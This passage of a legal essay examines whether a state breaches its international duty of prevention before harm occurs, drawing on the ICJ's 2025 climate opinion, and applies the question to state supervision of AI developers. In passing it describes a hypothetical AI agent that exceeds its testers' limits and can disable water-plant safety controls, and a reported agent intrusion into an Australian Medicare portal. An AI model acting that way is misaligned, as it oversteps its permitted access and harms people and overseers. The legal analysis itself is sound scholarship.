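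Paragraph 445 also weakens one ground for refusing to order cessation before harm occurs. In the 2015 road case, the Court refused to order cessation partly because Costa Rica's failure to assess the road was not then adversely affecting Nicaragua's rights. If a state must cease a continuing breach whether or not it has caused harm, the host state could not resist an order to start inspections merely by arguing that nothing has leaked yet.

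### Conduct "causing significant harm"

The last sentence of paragraph 429 best supports the host state. In it, the ICJ identified the wrongful act as conduct "causing significant harm to the climate system" in breach of a state's obligations, rather than the emission of gases itself. If this is a definition, harm is part of the wrongful act, and a state cannot commit it without causing harm.

The context suggests that the statement is not a definition. The Court was answering participants who doubted that state responsibility could work when many states contribute to a problem over many years, and its point was that emitting is not wrongful by itself. It had made the same point in paragraph 427 without treating harm as part of the wrong. In paragraph 430 it then discussed how difficult it may be to determine whether a state's breach "has caused significant harm to the climate system". That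 question makes sense only if the breach and the harm are separate.

A literal reading of paragraph 429 would also contradict paragraph 444, which lists failure to communicate a climate plan as a wrongful act, even though that failure does not itself cause warming. The sentence in paragraph 429 more naturally describes the states covered by question (b), all of which were assumed to have caused harm.

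Still, the sentence is unfortunate, because anyone who wants to limit the opinion will quote it. The Court could easily have left out the words about harm, as it did in its formal answer. The General Assembly had asked about states that "have caused significant harm", but the Court answered that a breach of "any obligations identified in response to question (a)" is an internationally wrongful act. That answer requires injury only for reparation.

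### Can the opinion be squared with Article 14(3)?

Under Article 14(3) of the articles on state responsibility, a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs. The ICJ did not discuss this rule in its opinion. In paragraph 423, it noted that some participants had relied on Article 14, which also covers continuing wrongful acts, to work out when states had breached their climate obligations. It left the timing of breaches to be decided case by case.

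The two are probably compatible, because the primary rule determines whether an obligation is event-based. In paragraph 409 the Court described the primary rule as a duty to take the measures within a state's power. A state breaches that duty by not taking them, so Article 14(3) does not apply. On this view, the Court answered in 2025 a question the International Law Commission had left open in 2001, and the rule under the Genocide Convention remains event-based.

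One difficulty is the Trail Smelter arbitration, which the Commission used as an example of Article 14(3) and the ICJ named, in paragraph 272, as the first recognition of the duty of prevention. The passage the ICJ quoted forbids a state to let its territory be used to cause injury by fumes, where the injury is serious and "established by clear and convincing evidence". A duty with that origin seems to be breached only when the injury occurs. The best answer is that since 1941 a ban on causing serious injury has developed into a duty to control risk. That describes the cases fairly, but the Court presented them as a continuous line and did not acknowledge any change.

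It is also strange that a state could breach its duty to prevent pollution when there is no pollution, but could breach its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. One would expect the stricter rule to apply to the graver danger. Perhaps judges hesitate to hold a government responsible in connection with a genocide that nobody committed, whereas supervising factories is routine work that judges can check at any time. The Court has not explained the difference. Until it does, a state's lawyers can argue that the 2007 rule is the general one and that the Court did not intend its 2025 opinion to change it.

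Under this reconciliation, the neighbouring state could show that a breach had occurred but not when, because a duty to take all measures within a state's power does not specify how often the state must inspect the plant.

### Is the matter resolved?

Two weeks after the opinion, Brunnée wrote that causing harm is not an element of the duty and that the Court "could not have been more explicit" about this (*The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, 2025, on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog). She had criticised the Court's 2010 and 2015 judgments on this point. On her reading, a state may be responsible as soon as its measures fall short of what the risk requires, and only a claim for compensation requires proof of harm. She also reads paragraph 289 as an attempt to overcome the sharp separation between procedural and substantive obligations.

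Brunnée is probably right about the duty, but she overstates how clearly the Court said so. In the quotation she relies on most, she joins part of paragraph 427, on failing to protect the climate system, to the words "whether the act causes harm or not" from paragraph 433, making a sentence the Court did not write. Paragraph 427 concerns attribution and paragraph 433 concerns responsibility in general, so a sceptic would dispute the connection between them. Paragraph 409, which her post does not cite, supports her better. The Court could have stated explicitly that a state may breach the duty of prevention even if no harm ever occurs.

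Another possible reason for caution is that states argued little about whether a breach can occur before harm does. IISD's *Summary report, 2–13 December 2024* (2024) recounts that speakers at the hearings debated when states had known enough about emissions to owe a duty of due diligence. Some stressed that the climate treaties take a facilitative, non-punitive approach to compliance, while others wanted wrongful acts to stop and victims to receive compensation. In the opinion, the ICJ recorded further objections that emitting greenhouse gases is not wrongful as such, that nobody can prove causation, and that the climate treaties displace the general rules on responsibility. None of these arguments was that a careless state commits no breach until harm occurs, and the Court neither recorded nor answered such a claim in its discussion of responsibility.

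A later court could limit the opinion to climate change. Climate harm is already happening, and the ICJ said in paragraph 137 that the character of the risk is "indisputably established". That allowed the Court to identify a general standard of conduct for every state. In a case about a single chemical plant, a court would have to assess what was reasonable in the circumstances, and the host state would dispute both the risk and how many inspections were needed. The neighbouring state might then lose on the evidence despite having a good legal argument, though this is less likely if the host state carried out no inspections at all.

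### The opinion's authority

As Foster explains, advisory opinions do not bind states, though they often clarify binding law. The ICJ did not find that any particular state had breached its obligations and left that question to case-by-case assessment.

All fourteen judges voted for every point of the operative part, the formal answers at the end of the opinion. There they answered that any breach of the obligations they identified is a wrongful act, but they did not expressly state that a state can breach the duty of prevention without harm occurring. Paragraphs 409 and 433 belong to the reasoning, on which the judges did not vote separately. Eleven of the judges also added an opinion or declaration, alone or with colleagues.

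The opinion covers more than climate change, because in paragraph 409 the ICJ referred to significant harm to "the environment, including to the climate system". It would be difficult to exclude toxic gas drifting into a neighbouring country from that wording. The Court also repeated its 1996 statement that the environment represents people's living space and their health. But the duty it described concerns the environment, so the opinion is not direct authority on other kinds of danger.

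### The Rabat resolution

A month later, the Institute of International Law drafted its own rules. The Institute is a private association of international lawyers that adopts resolutions on what the law is or should become. Its *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), from its session in Rabat, cover the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace.

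Article 2 requires states to prevent harm "in accordance with the substantive and procedural obligations set out in this Resolution". Those obligations depend on risk. Under Article 3, a state must exercise due diligence over every activity under its jurisdiction or control that entails, or may entail, a risk of harm. The state must adopt appropriate rules and enforce them with adequate vigilance, including against private operators. Article 5 requires an assessment before a proposed activity begins if there are "plausible indications" that it may cause harm. Article 1 defines risk to include a low probability of disastrous impacts, as the International Law Commission's prevention articles do.

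The duties to notify and consult in Article 6 cover existing activities as well as proposed ones, whereas the ICJ had described the corresponding duty only for planned activities. The Institute's version would do more for a neighbouring state that learns late of the danger from a plant already running.

Article 7 entitles any state to invoke responsibility for a breach of these obligations. The Institute of International Law did not make harm a condition, but it did not expressly say that harm is unnecessary, so one could still argue that the duty to "prevent harm" in Article 2 is breached only when harm occurs. That reading would be strained, because each specific duty in the text arises from a risk or an indication of one.

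The resolution is good evidence that the risk-based view has expert support, but it is not fully independent of Brunnée's argument, because she and Schrijver were its rapporteurs. The Institute of International Law also described its aim as "clarification and progressive development", so some of the text may propose new law rather than state existing law. Because of its geographical limit, the resolution would not apply to the plant in the border example if the gas could reach only the neighbouring state.

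## Could lax supervision of AI developers already be a breach?

A company that develops advanced AI raises the same question of timing as the chemical plant, but first we have to ask whether the state owes other countries any care over the company at all. A state clearly owes its neighbours reasonable care over a tank of toxic gas. Whether it owes other countries care over an AI developer is less clear, because no international court has applied the duty of prevention to AI. If there is no such duty, a government doesn't commit a breach by ignoring its AI companies, even if doing so may be reckless.

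A claimant could look for the duty in the environmental law of prevention, in the broader rule from the Corfu Channel case, or in the rules on due diligence in cyberspace. The strongest authority for breach without harm comes from environmental law, but of the three sources it is the least suited to AI. The cyber rules fit AI better, but states disagree about whether they are binding, and they mostly concern attacks that have already begun.

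### The environmental duty

Some harm from AI would be environmental in the ordinary sense. If a data centre's generators send smoke over a border, the duty of prevention applies as it would to any other smoke. It probably also applies if an AI system controlling a chemical plant's valves releases gas, because running the plant is a hazardous activity regardless of who or what controls it.

The harms that people fear most from advanced AI fit the Commission's 2001 prevention articles badly, because the articles cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little human direction, might break into a foreign hospital's network. Or an AI model might help someone in another country make a weapon. Training a model has few physical consequences apart from the electricity it uses and the heat it produces, and the person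 who builds the weapon makes a separate decision, as does someone who fires a stockpiled one.

A claimant can fairly reply that the Commission set this limit to keep its subject manageable, so the limit does not show where customary law stops. But that shows only that the duty might cover AI. The claimant still needs evidence that states accept the duty for AI, and the 2025 climate opinion provides little because it concerns harm to the environment. The Court described the environment as people's living space and health, which might help if an AI-designed pathogen spread through air or livestock but would not help a state whose banks had stopped working.

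In *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, a lecture at Cambridge, Ridings (2026) points out that the Court did not expressly say whether a broader obligation covers other harms to states' rights and interests. She asks whether the Court has allowed for such an obligation or has confined due diligence to a standard attached to other rules, and the answer matters a great deal for AI.

### The Corfu Channel rule

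The Corfu Channel rule is not limited to environmental matters. It forbids a state from knowingly letting its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights, and the case concerned naval mines, which, like malicious software, are not an environmental matter. In *La diligence due en droit international*, her outline for the Commission's project, Ridings (2024) traces due diligence in the case law to the similar idea that states had to prevent the use of their territory for activities that infringed other states' rights and interests *or* caused them damage.

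The "or" helps a claimant because it suggests that a state can complain of an infringed right without proving damage, but the right must still have been infringed. An AI agent that enters a foreign government's computers and takes nothing might infringe that state's rights without damaging it. If a dangerous model has never left the developer's building, no one's rights have been infringed, even if the government supervises it badly.

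It is also uncertain which rights count. Ridings lists this among the problems the climate opinions did not resolve. A state whose citizens died at home because of a foreign AI system would have a strong case that the system had infringed its rights. If the same system caused a stock market crash, the case would be much weaker, because states have no general right to stable share prices.

It may also be unclear where the activity takes place, since a developer may have its headquarters in one state, its servers in a second and its customers around the world. Oyarzábal wants the Commission to decide whether due diligence is fundamentally about territory or about how states should behave internationally. On the second view, the state that can regulate the company would owe a duty even if the servers were abroad. He also reports that several states argued in the climate proceedings for a due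 diligence duty that has a lower threshold of harm and extends beyond the environment. Those arguments show that some governments support the broader rule, but not that states generally accept it.

### Due diligence in cyberspace

States have recently revived the Corfu Channel rule to explain how international law applies online. UNIDIR recounts that in 2015 a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on a voluntary norm that a state should not knowingly let anyone use digital means to commit internationally wrongful acts from its territory. In 2021 a second group explained that a state counts as knowing of such an act if it is "aware or has been notified in good faith" of it. The state should then take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the act, but need not monitor everything on its networks.

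This helps a state that is already under attack. If a foreign AI agent is inside its tax office's computers, it can notify the government of the state where the agent is running, and that government can no longer say it didn't know. But the norm is less useful against a government that has supervised its AI developers poorly for years if no attack has occurred. There is no wrongful act to detect or stop, and the notifying state could only describe what it fears.

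Governments disagree about whether any of this is binding. The Netherlands told its parliament in 2019 that it regards due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation in its own right, but one that applies only when the affected state suffers sufficiently serious consequences. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced that a cyber-specific obligation had crystallised. Digital Watch, a digital policy monitor, reported that at the last session of a five-year United Nations working group on cyber security, the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed that the draft text did not adequately reflect their discussions of due diligence. Switzerland, speaking for itself and 32 other states, was still calling for clarity on how international law applies to conduct in cyberspace, according to a United Nations transcript.

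The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is more definite and treats due diligence as binding. It is a restatement of cyber law by an international group of experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. Its rule concerns cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for them, even without physical damage. That wording does not cover a state whose territory nobody has misused. The experts also rejected a general duty to take preventive measures, although they accepted that a state may have to act against a particular operation that someone is preparing. On their view, a lack of AI inspectors would not by itself put a state in breach.

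Caution about a preventive duty makes sense for ordinary computers. A government that had to prevent every misuse would need to watch everybody's machines, which would greatly reduce privacy. The argument is much weaker for the most capable AI models, because only a few companies can train them and a government can inspect those companies without reading anybody's messages. States therefore have good reason to accept a preventive duty over AI developers, but this does not show that they have accepted one.

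| Legal basis | Does it cover AI? | Must something happen before there is a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental duty of prevention | Only where the harm is environmental | Probably not, after the 2025 climate opinion |
| Corfu Channel rule | Plausibly, where an AI system infringes another state's rights | Unsettled, though the wording refers to acts contrary to those rights |
| Due diligence in cyberspace | Yes, where an AI system carries out a cyber operation | On the Tallinn experts' view, there must be at least a particular operation under way or in preparation |

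A claimant would therefore probably combine the sources, relying on the Corfu Channel rule for a duty that is not limited to the environment, and on the environmental cases for what reasonable care involves and when a state breaches the duty. The International Law Commission is now studying a question close to whether a claimant can combine them this way.

### The Commission's current project

The International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme in 2025. Ridings's first report, A/CN.4/792, is dated 4 March 2026. According to a Commission guide (International Law Commission, 2026), the report reviews method and terminology, the Commission's earlier work, and material from the late nineteenth century onwards, and lists issues to examine.

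According to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026), Ridings introduced the report on 29 June, members debated it, and she summed up on 7 July. On 28 July the Commission adopted a chapter on the topic for its annual report. The bulletin records no draft provisions on due diligence, although the Commission sent ten draft articles on piracy to its drafting committee at the same session. The UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026) states that the General Assembly recommended 26 October 2026 as the date for governments to begin discussing the Commission's work. The latest outcome is therefore a debate, and a claimant cannot yet cite the project as settling anything.

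Members are debating whether due diligence is a free-standing duty or only a standard attached to other rules, and the answer matters for AI. If it is a free-standing duty, a claimant could argue that a state must take reasonable care over any serious danger to other states, including AI, and breaches the duty by failing to do so. If it is only a standard, the claimant must find another rule to attach it to, and environmental law is of limited help.

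Oyarzábal proposed an arrangement that falls between the two. A broad no-harm rule would be the foundation, the prevention principle would elaborate it for the environment, and due diligence would remain the standard for judging compliance. This would remove a good deal of confusion, but it would create a problem for AI cases. On his account, the significance threshold and the impact assessment requirement belong to the environmental principle. A claimant in an AI case could therefore rely only on a duty not to allow harmful activities, and the host state would reply that its developer's activities have not harmed anyone.

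His view of the distinction between conduct and result helps the claimant more. He argued that where a primary rule specifies what due diligence requires, carrying out that conduct is itself the relevant result. If a rule required a government to inspect AI developers, failing to inspect them would be a failure to achieve that result, and nobody would need to wait for an accident. However, the argument depends on a rule that specifies what a government must do, and no such rule exists for AI.

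Oyarzábal also cautioned against treating environmental law as a template for other fields. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, discontinued its study group on due diligence because it could not find a workable method for comparing different fields. The concern is reasonable, since a rule that makes sense for a river, where both states can measure the water, may not make sense for software that a government can barely evaluate. But it is mostly about details, such as how to assess a risk or whom to notify. The basic idea that a government should find out about serious dangers on its territory does not depend on anything specific to rivers.

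### What a claimant would have to prove

Even if a court accepts that states have a general duty of prevention and can breach it without harm occurring, the claimant must still show that there was a foreseeable risk of serious harm, that the government knew or should have known of it, that the government had the capacity to act, and that there was a reasonable measure it did not take.

In a hypothetical case, State A hosts a developer whose agents can operate computers by themselves. In March, the developer's own tests show that its newest agent can disable the safety controls of water treatment plants and sometimes exceeds the limits its testers set. The developer sends the results to a ministry in April. State A has no licensing system, no inspectors and no rule on reporting incidents, and the ministry files the results without reading them. The developer releases the agent in June. By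 September nothing has gone wrong, but State B, whose water plants use the same controls, has learned about the tests and complains.

State B can establish the risk from the developer's own test results. It has to describe how the harm would happen, not just point out that AI is powerful. Here it can identify which plants are exposed and what the agent can do to them. State A could dispute this by showing that the tests were unrealistic or that the released version no longer had the tested ability.

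State A's knowledge is easy to establish because the ministry received the results. If the developer had kept them to itself, State B would have to rely on what State A should have known. Courts have accepted such constructive knowledge in some settings, and Oyarzábal argues that states with greater technological capability should be expected to know more. A government that buys the developer's products for its own security services would struggle to claim that it had no means of understanding them. That claim would be more credible from a government with only two officials working on digital policy, at least until another state offered help.

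Capacity has a legal and a practical side. UNIDIR notes that the state should have power over the source of the risk. State A has that power while the developer keeps the agent on domestic servers, but loses much of it if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run a copy. A government need not act on the day it receives a report, but it must act while it can still affect the outcome. The best date for a breach is therefore probably between April, when State A learned of the danger, and June, when the agent was released.

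Some of the missing measures give State B stronger grounds for a claim than others. The duty to assess risk has the firmest support, because the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica breached customary law by not assessing the environmental impact of a road it built. A claim about inspection can draw on the Court's statements about vigilance and control over private operators, though some of those rest on treaties. The Commission's prevention articles call for states to authorise hazardous activities in advance, which supports a claim about licensing, and require them to warn other states of an emergency. A claim about ordinary notification is harder because, on the Court's reasoning, the duty to notify arises only after an assessment has confirmed the risk. State A's failure to assess might therefore leave State B with one breach instead of two. A rule on incident reporting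 has little direct authority, but it is hard to see how a government could monitor a developer that is free to conceal its accidents.

The claim becomes weaker quite quickly as State A does more.

| What State A did before the release | State B's likely position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Strong on lack of care, if the duty exists |
| Passed a law but appointed no inspectors | Still strong, because due diligence includes enforcement |
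| Relied on the developer's published promises | Fairly strong, unless State A checked that the developer kept them |
| Tested the agent with competent experts and judged it safe | Weak, even if State B's experts disagree |

A court would compare what the ministry did with what a reasonable government would have done. State B does not have to prove that State A meant any harm, or even that its officials thought the agent was dangerous, and the minister's sincere belief that AI is harmless would not be a defence. Ridings asks whether due diligence brings fault back "through the back door", since the Commission had left fault out of the general rules on responsibility. In this example it does so only in the limited sense that the ministry's conduct is judged against that of a reasonable government.

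### A likely accident and an unlikely catastrophe

How much care State A owes depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In an invented example, two models could harm people abroad over the next year. The first has a 50 per cent chance of harming 1,000 people, and the second has a 0.1 per cent chance of harming 100 million.

The expected number of victims is 500 for the first model and 100,000 for the second, so by that measure the second is 200 times worse. Courts do not decide cases by expected value, and none has said that the care a state owes rises in proportion to it. But the comparison is still legally relevant, because the 2001 articles and the climate opinion both consider probability and magnitude together. The Institute of International Law also lists the probability and degree of risk among the factors that determine the standard of conduct.

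A government would struggle to justify dealing only with the first model, even though that model's accident is likely and would be embarrassing. If inspections could eliminate the first risk but reduce the second by only a tenth, they would prevent 500 expected harms from the first model and 10,000 from the second. If State A has the resources to inspect the first developer, it needs a good reason for ignoring the second.

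State B would have difficulty proving the risk, especially for the second model. It could probably find near misses or smaller accidents involving the first model, but experience would provide almost no evidence about the second. If the second model's risk stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, there would be about a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. State B would have to rely on tests and expert argument, and State A would say that the figure was made up.

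Even if 0.1 per cent is 200 times too high and the true probability is one in 200,000, the expected toll still equals that of the first model, so State B does not have to defend the exact number. It does have to show that the probability is somewhere in this range rather than one in a trillion, and a judge who is sceptical of the whole scenario might not accept even that. In the 2015 road case, the Court dismissed a warning about future toxic spills as speculative, and toxic spills are a far more familiar danger than an AI catastrophe.

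Judges also have good reason to be careful, because if any imaginable catastrophe created a legal duty, a state could object to almost anything its rival did by describing a terrible enough outcome. The foreseeability requirement prevents this, since a properly informed observer must be able to see how the harm could come about. For the second model, State B should therefore put most of its effort into explaining how harm originating in the developer's building could reach the 100 million victims, and less into the percentage.

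### The Medicare portal

In 2026 an agent built by OpenAI, an American company, gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident matters legally because it was real and its effects crossed a border.

OpenAI is a private company, so the United States is not automatically responsible for what the agent did. Its responsibility would depend on whether the American government had taken reasonable care in supervising the company. Access to a portal does not prove significant harm either. That would depend on what the agent did there, what information it reached and how the intrusion affected Australia. If a breach required harm, Australia would first have to establish those facts.

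The incident is more useful for a claim based on risk. It is evidence that an agent from one country can reach a government system in another. It is also evidence of notice, because once the American authorities knew about it, they could not call a similar intrusion unforeseeable. Other governments that host comparable developers would also find that hard to argue, since a reasonable government follows what happens in the industry it regulates.

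However, notice affects only how a state's later conduct is judged. The intrusion does not show that the United States was careless beforehand, unless its officials ignored earlier warnings. Their response would matter more. The episode could become evidence of diligence if they investigated and made the company correct the problem, but it would help a later claimant considerably if they learned of it and left everything to the company.

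An agent's entry into a health insurance portal is good evidence that other agents may enter other portals, but much weaker evidence that an AI system could kill 100 million people. A claimant would need separate evidence of the more dangerous abilities and would lose credibility by inferring them from the portal incident.

### Existing domestic rules

A government accused of doing nothing to supervise AI developers will cite its own laws. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the models, protect them against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. Under international law, California's conduct counts as conduct of the United States, so the federal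 government could rely on the California law even though Congress did not pass it.

These rules make it harder to argue that states with major developers have taken no care. They also help claimants against a government without such rules, because they show that testing and incident reporting are feasible. State A in the invented case, for example, would struggle to argue that incident reporting was impossible if other governments already required it.

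But a statute is only part of due diligence, and the chemical plant's host state had one too. A claimant would want to know whether the regulator has technical staff, whether it can examine a model before release, and what it does with the reports it receives. Neither the European nor the Californian law requires a developer to obtain a licence before training a model, so much depends on supervision during and after development. Inferring a breach from the lack of licensing alone would be unfair, since a state may choose among adequate measures.

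Whom the rules protect also matters. The AI Act defines the serious risks of these models by their impact on the European Union's market, so an accident that affected only people outside the EU might receive less attention, even though the duty of prevention protects them. A model that is dangerous outside the EU is usually dangerous inside it too, but this gap in the definition would matter if a developer withheld a risky product at home and sold it abroad.

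### Disputed risk, uncertain standards and secrecy

State A's best objection is that experts disagree about whether advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous. In the climate opinion, the Court could call the risk indisputably established, but nobody could say that about an AI catastrophe. If the developer's scientists think the danger is remote and State B's think it is serious, a court has no obvious way to choose between them.

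Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the precautionary principle obliges states under international law to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI. They rightly take into account that states cannot wait for proof of extinction. But the Court held in *Pulp Mills* that precaution does not shift the burden of proof, so State B will not win its case on uncertainty alone. It would also have to persuade the court to treat an AI risk like an environmental one.

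State B can respond by asking for less. The more disputed the risk is, the more State B should focus on State A's failure to investigate rather than demand a ban or an expensive licensing system. If some informed people think there is a real chance of disaster and others think there is none, a reasonable government would want to find out who is right, and an assessment costs little compared with halting development.

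State A can also object that there is no agreed international standard for supervising AI. Ridings notes that the climate opinions called their standard "stringent" without explaining what this requires beyond an ordinary standard. With AI, governments disagree even about the ordinary standard, such as how many tests a developer should run and what result should stop a release. A court that settled these details would be writing regulations that governments have not negotiated.

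This objection is serious if State A has a regulator whose tests State B considers too lenient, but much weaker if State A has no regulator. A government that has received an alarming report should read it, however many tests it ought to require. Industry practice and other countries' laws can help a court identify a minimum standard, but if every government is equally careless, the comparison will make State A look reasonable.

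Secrecy may be the most difficult practical obstacle. AI models are valuable trade secrets and some have military uses, so State A may refuse to disclose what its regulator knows, and State B cannot inspect the developer. In a river dispute, State B could at least sample the water on its own side of the border, but it cannot test an unreleased model.

In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal. State A could cite this when it withholds its test results. In the same judgment, the Court also accepted circumstantial evidence, and State B would rely on that. Published safety reports, former employees and the developer's statements might be enough to show that the danger was known. Showing that the government did nothing about it is harder, because State A can always claim that its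 supervision was thorough but classified. A court would not have to believe this without evidence, and State A could support its claim without revealing how the model works, for instance by showing which agency was responsible, what powers it had and when it visited the developer.

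## What may other states lawfully do before harm occurs?

A state that could prove its neighbour was supervising AI developers carelessly would still need a lawful way to respond. It could claim compensation after an ordinary accident, but after the worst kind there might be no state left to make a claim. This is the main practical reason for wanting carelessness to be a breach before it causes harm.

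### A catastrophe without a claimant

The argument has four steps:

1. A state owes reparation only for damage, and another state has to claim it.
2. A large enough catastrophe could destroy every state able to make a claim, along with the courts and the government that would have to pay.
3. If carelessness becomes a breach only when harm occurs, no state has a claim before the catastrophe either.
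4. Nobody could then enforce the duty to prevent that catastrophe at any time, although states have more reason to prevent it than any other.

The first step is settled law, which the ICJ repeated in paragraph 449 of the climate opinion.

The problem also weakens the incentive to take precautions. Suppose proper inspections of a plant would cost $50 million over ten years and remove a 1 per cent chance of a leak for which the host state would owe $20 billion. The expected compensation is $200 million, so even a government that cared only about its budget would pay for the inspections. If the accident would instead kill everyone, the expected compensation is zero. The government would still have other reasons to prevent it, since its own people would die, but the prospect of paying compensation would not add to those reasons. Economists call a milder version of this the judgment-proof problem,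 in which a firm that could never pay for the damage it might do has too little financial reason to be careful.

Some states would survive most catastrophes. If an accident destroyed one country's government, other states could in some cases claim reparation on behalf of the victims, but no claim would be possible if no state survived. Jackson and Paddeu (2026) explain in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations* that without such claims, a state could avoid reparation whenever its breach injured no state individually. They note that the Court first accepted such claims in its 2025 opinion.

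More importantly, the argument shows why it would be useful for the law to recognise a breach before harm, but not that the law does so. States have left dangerous gaps in customary law before. The victims of a completed genocide can't bring a claim either, yet the Court held in *Bosnia v. Serbia* that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. Where a legal text allows two readings, a judge may reasonably prefer the one that lets somebody enforce the rule. The argument can therefore support reading the climate opinion to mean that a careless state is in breach before harm occurs, but it could not establish that breach if the Court had said the opposite.

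Nor is a breach enough by itself. Some state must have the right to complain of it, and a means of doing so.

### Who may complain

A state "invokes" responsibility when it makes a formal claim, starts a case or takes countermeasures. Article 42 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility gives an injured state the right to do this. A state can be injured in this sense without suffering any harm. According to the Commission's commentary, it is enough that the other state breached an obligation owed to it individually. For example, a host government owes the protection of an embassy to the country that sent the diplomats, and a riverside state owes some duties about a shared river to another riverside state.

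If a treaty between the two states requires yearly inspections of the chemical plant, the neighbour is an injured state as soon as the host state misses one. Under customary law, the neighbour's claim to be an injured state is less certain but still good, because a duty to keep gas away from the town across the border resembles the river duties and would most obviously be owed to the neighbour.

A state also counts as injured if a breach of a duty owed to many states "specially affects" it. The commentary's example is pollution of the high seas that closes the fisheries of one coastal state. The neighbouring state could argue that it is specially affected because it is two kilometres from the gas, but the example involves harm that has already happened, and the Commission left the test to be decided case by case.

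Article 42 also covers treaties, such as disarmament treaties, in which each party keeps its promise on the condition that all the others keep theirs. If one party breaches the treaty in a way that undermines the whole bargain, every other party is an injured state, even if none has suffered measurable damage. No such treaty exists for AI, but an agreement between governments to limit the training of dangerous models would probably work this way, because none of them would want to hold back alone.

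Article 48 lets a state that is not injured invoke responsibility for the breach of an obligation *erga omnes*, meaning one owed to the international community as a whole. Claims in a shared interest are older than the articles. When Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal in 1921, four states sued under a treaty clause. France claimed and received compensation, while Japan, which had no economic interest in the voyage, sought only a declaration. In 1966, however, the International Court of Justice rejected claims by Ethiopia and Liberia over South Africa's rule of what is now Namibia. The Commission deliberately departed from that decision when it wrote Article 48.

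In paragraphs 440 to 443 of the climate opinion, the ICJ applied Article 48 to greenhouse gas emissions. It reasoned that all states share an interest in protecting "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas", and therefore concluded that duties to protect the environment from emissions, including the customary duty of prevention, are obligations *erga omnes*. This means any state may complain when another breaches them. A state that is not injured may demand that the breach stop, ask for guarantees against repetition, and claim reparation for the victims, but not for itself.

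### Would a duty concerning AI be owed to everyone?

Paragraph 440 refers to the obligation "to prevent significant transboundary harm" in a sentence about emissions, though a claimant in an AI case might try to quote those words alone. The Court based its conclusion on the atmosphere and the high seas, which are commons, unlike a privately owned AI model.

Jackson and Paddeu find the Court's reasoning on which obligations apply *erga omnes* underdeveloped. In earlier cases, the Court had looked for a common interest and an additional factor, such as the importance of the rights at stake or a duty that a state cannot perform towards one country at a time. In 2025, it wrote that only "certain" rules about common goods create obligations *erga omnes*, but gave no test for identifying them.

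Under the older approach, the answer probably depends on the harm. If a model could kill people everywhere, a government cannot supervise it carefully for some states and not others. Its duty, if it has one, is therefore indivisible, and all states share an interest in human survival. The risk that an AI agent might break into one foreign hospital, by contrast, is a matter between two states. A state could therefore owe a duty to supervise the same developer to all states because of one danger and to a single state because of another.

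It is difficult to limit which obligations are owed to the international community as a whole (*erga omnes*). Jackson and Paddeu quote the lawyer James Crawford, who asked which international obligations do *not* protect a collective interest in some sense. If an obligation's importance were enough to make it *erga omnes*, any state could complain of almost any serious breach anywhere. The International Law Commission placed the identification of these obligations on its long-term programme of work in 2025. The Institute of International Law declared duties of prevention *erga omnes* the same year, but confined its text to the environment. It is plausible that duties to prevent AI catastrophes are also owed *erga omnes*, but no court has accepted this.

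### Protest and requests for information

Without waiting for harm, a concerned state has the following means, listed roughly from the least legally demanding to the most.

| Means | Must the other state already be in breach? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Protest or request for information | No | The other state may ignore it |
| Retorsion | No | A treaty may forbid the measure, and a weak state has little to withhold |
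| Court claim for cessation | Yes | Both states must have consented to the court's jurisdiction |
| Provisional measures | A plausible claim is enough | Consent again, and the danger must be imminent |
| Advisory opinion | No | A United Nations body must ask for it, and it does not bind states |
| Countermeasures | Yes | The response must be proportionate, and only an injured state clearly has the right |

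Any state may protest. According to the commentary in the United Nations collection, a protest does not count as invoking responsibility, so the protesting state need not show that it is injured or has a special interest. A protest can still have legal effects. A state that knows about a breach and says nothing for years may lose its right to complain, and a government that has received a detailed warning can no longer claim ignorance.

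Under the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, a neighbouring state that has reasonable grounds to think an existing or planned activity may cause it significant harm can ask the state of origin to share what it knows. The request must include a documented explanation. If the state of origin replies that it has no duty to notify, it must give documented reasons, and the neighbouring state can then require consultations. During these, the state of origin should take feasible steps to reduce the risk and may have to suspend the activity for a reasonable time.

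This procedure is weak because the articles are not a treaty, so a government that refuses to follow it has not broken a promise to do so. The articles also let a government withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, provided that it co-operates in good faith and supplies what it can. An AI developer's host state would probably invoke both exceptions immediately.

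### Retorsion

A state may also respond with retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation. It could cut voluntary aid, limit diplomatic contact, or stop selling advanced chips to companies that no regulator supervises. It may do this without going to court, and even if the other state has breached no obligation, simply because it dislikes its neighbour's AI policy.

Whether a measure is lawful depends on the treaties between the two states. The United States imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua in 1985. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the embargo did not violate the customary rule against intervention but did breach a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. A state planning to ban foreign AI products would therefore have to check its trade agreements, including any exceptions for security or public safety.

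Retorsion also favours powerful states. A state that produces chipmaking machines can withhold them, whereas a small island state may have little that the developer's government wants. Small states therefore have the most to gain from a legal claim.

### A claim for cessation

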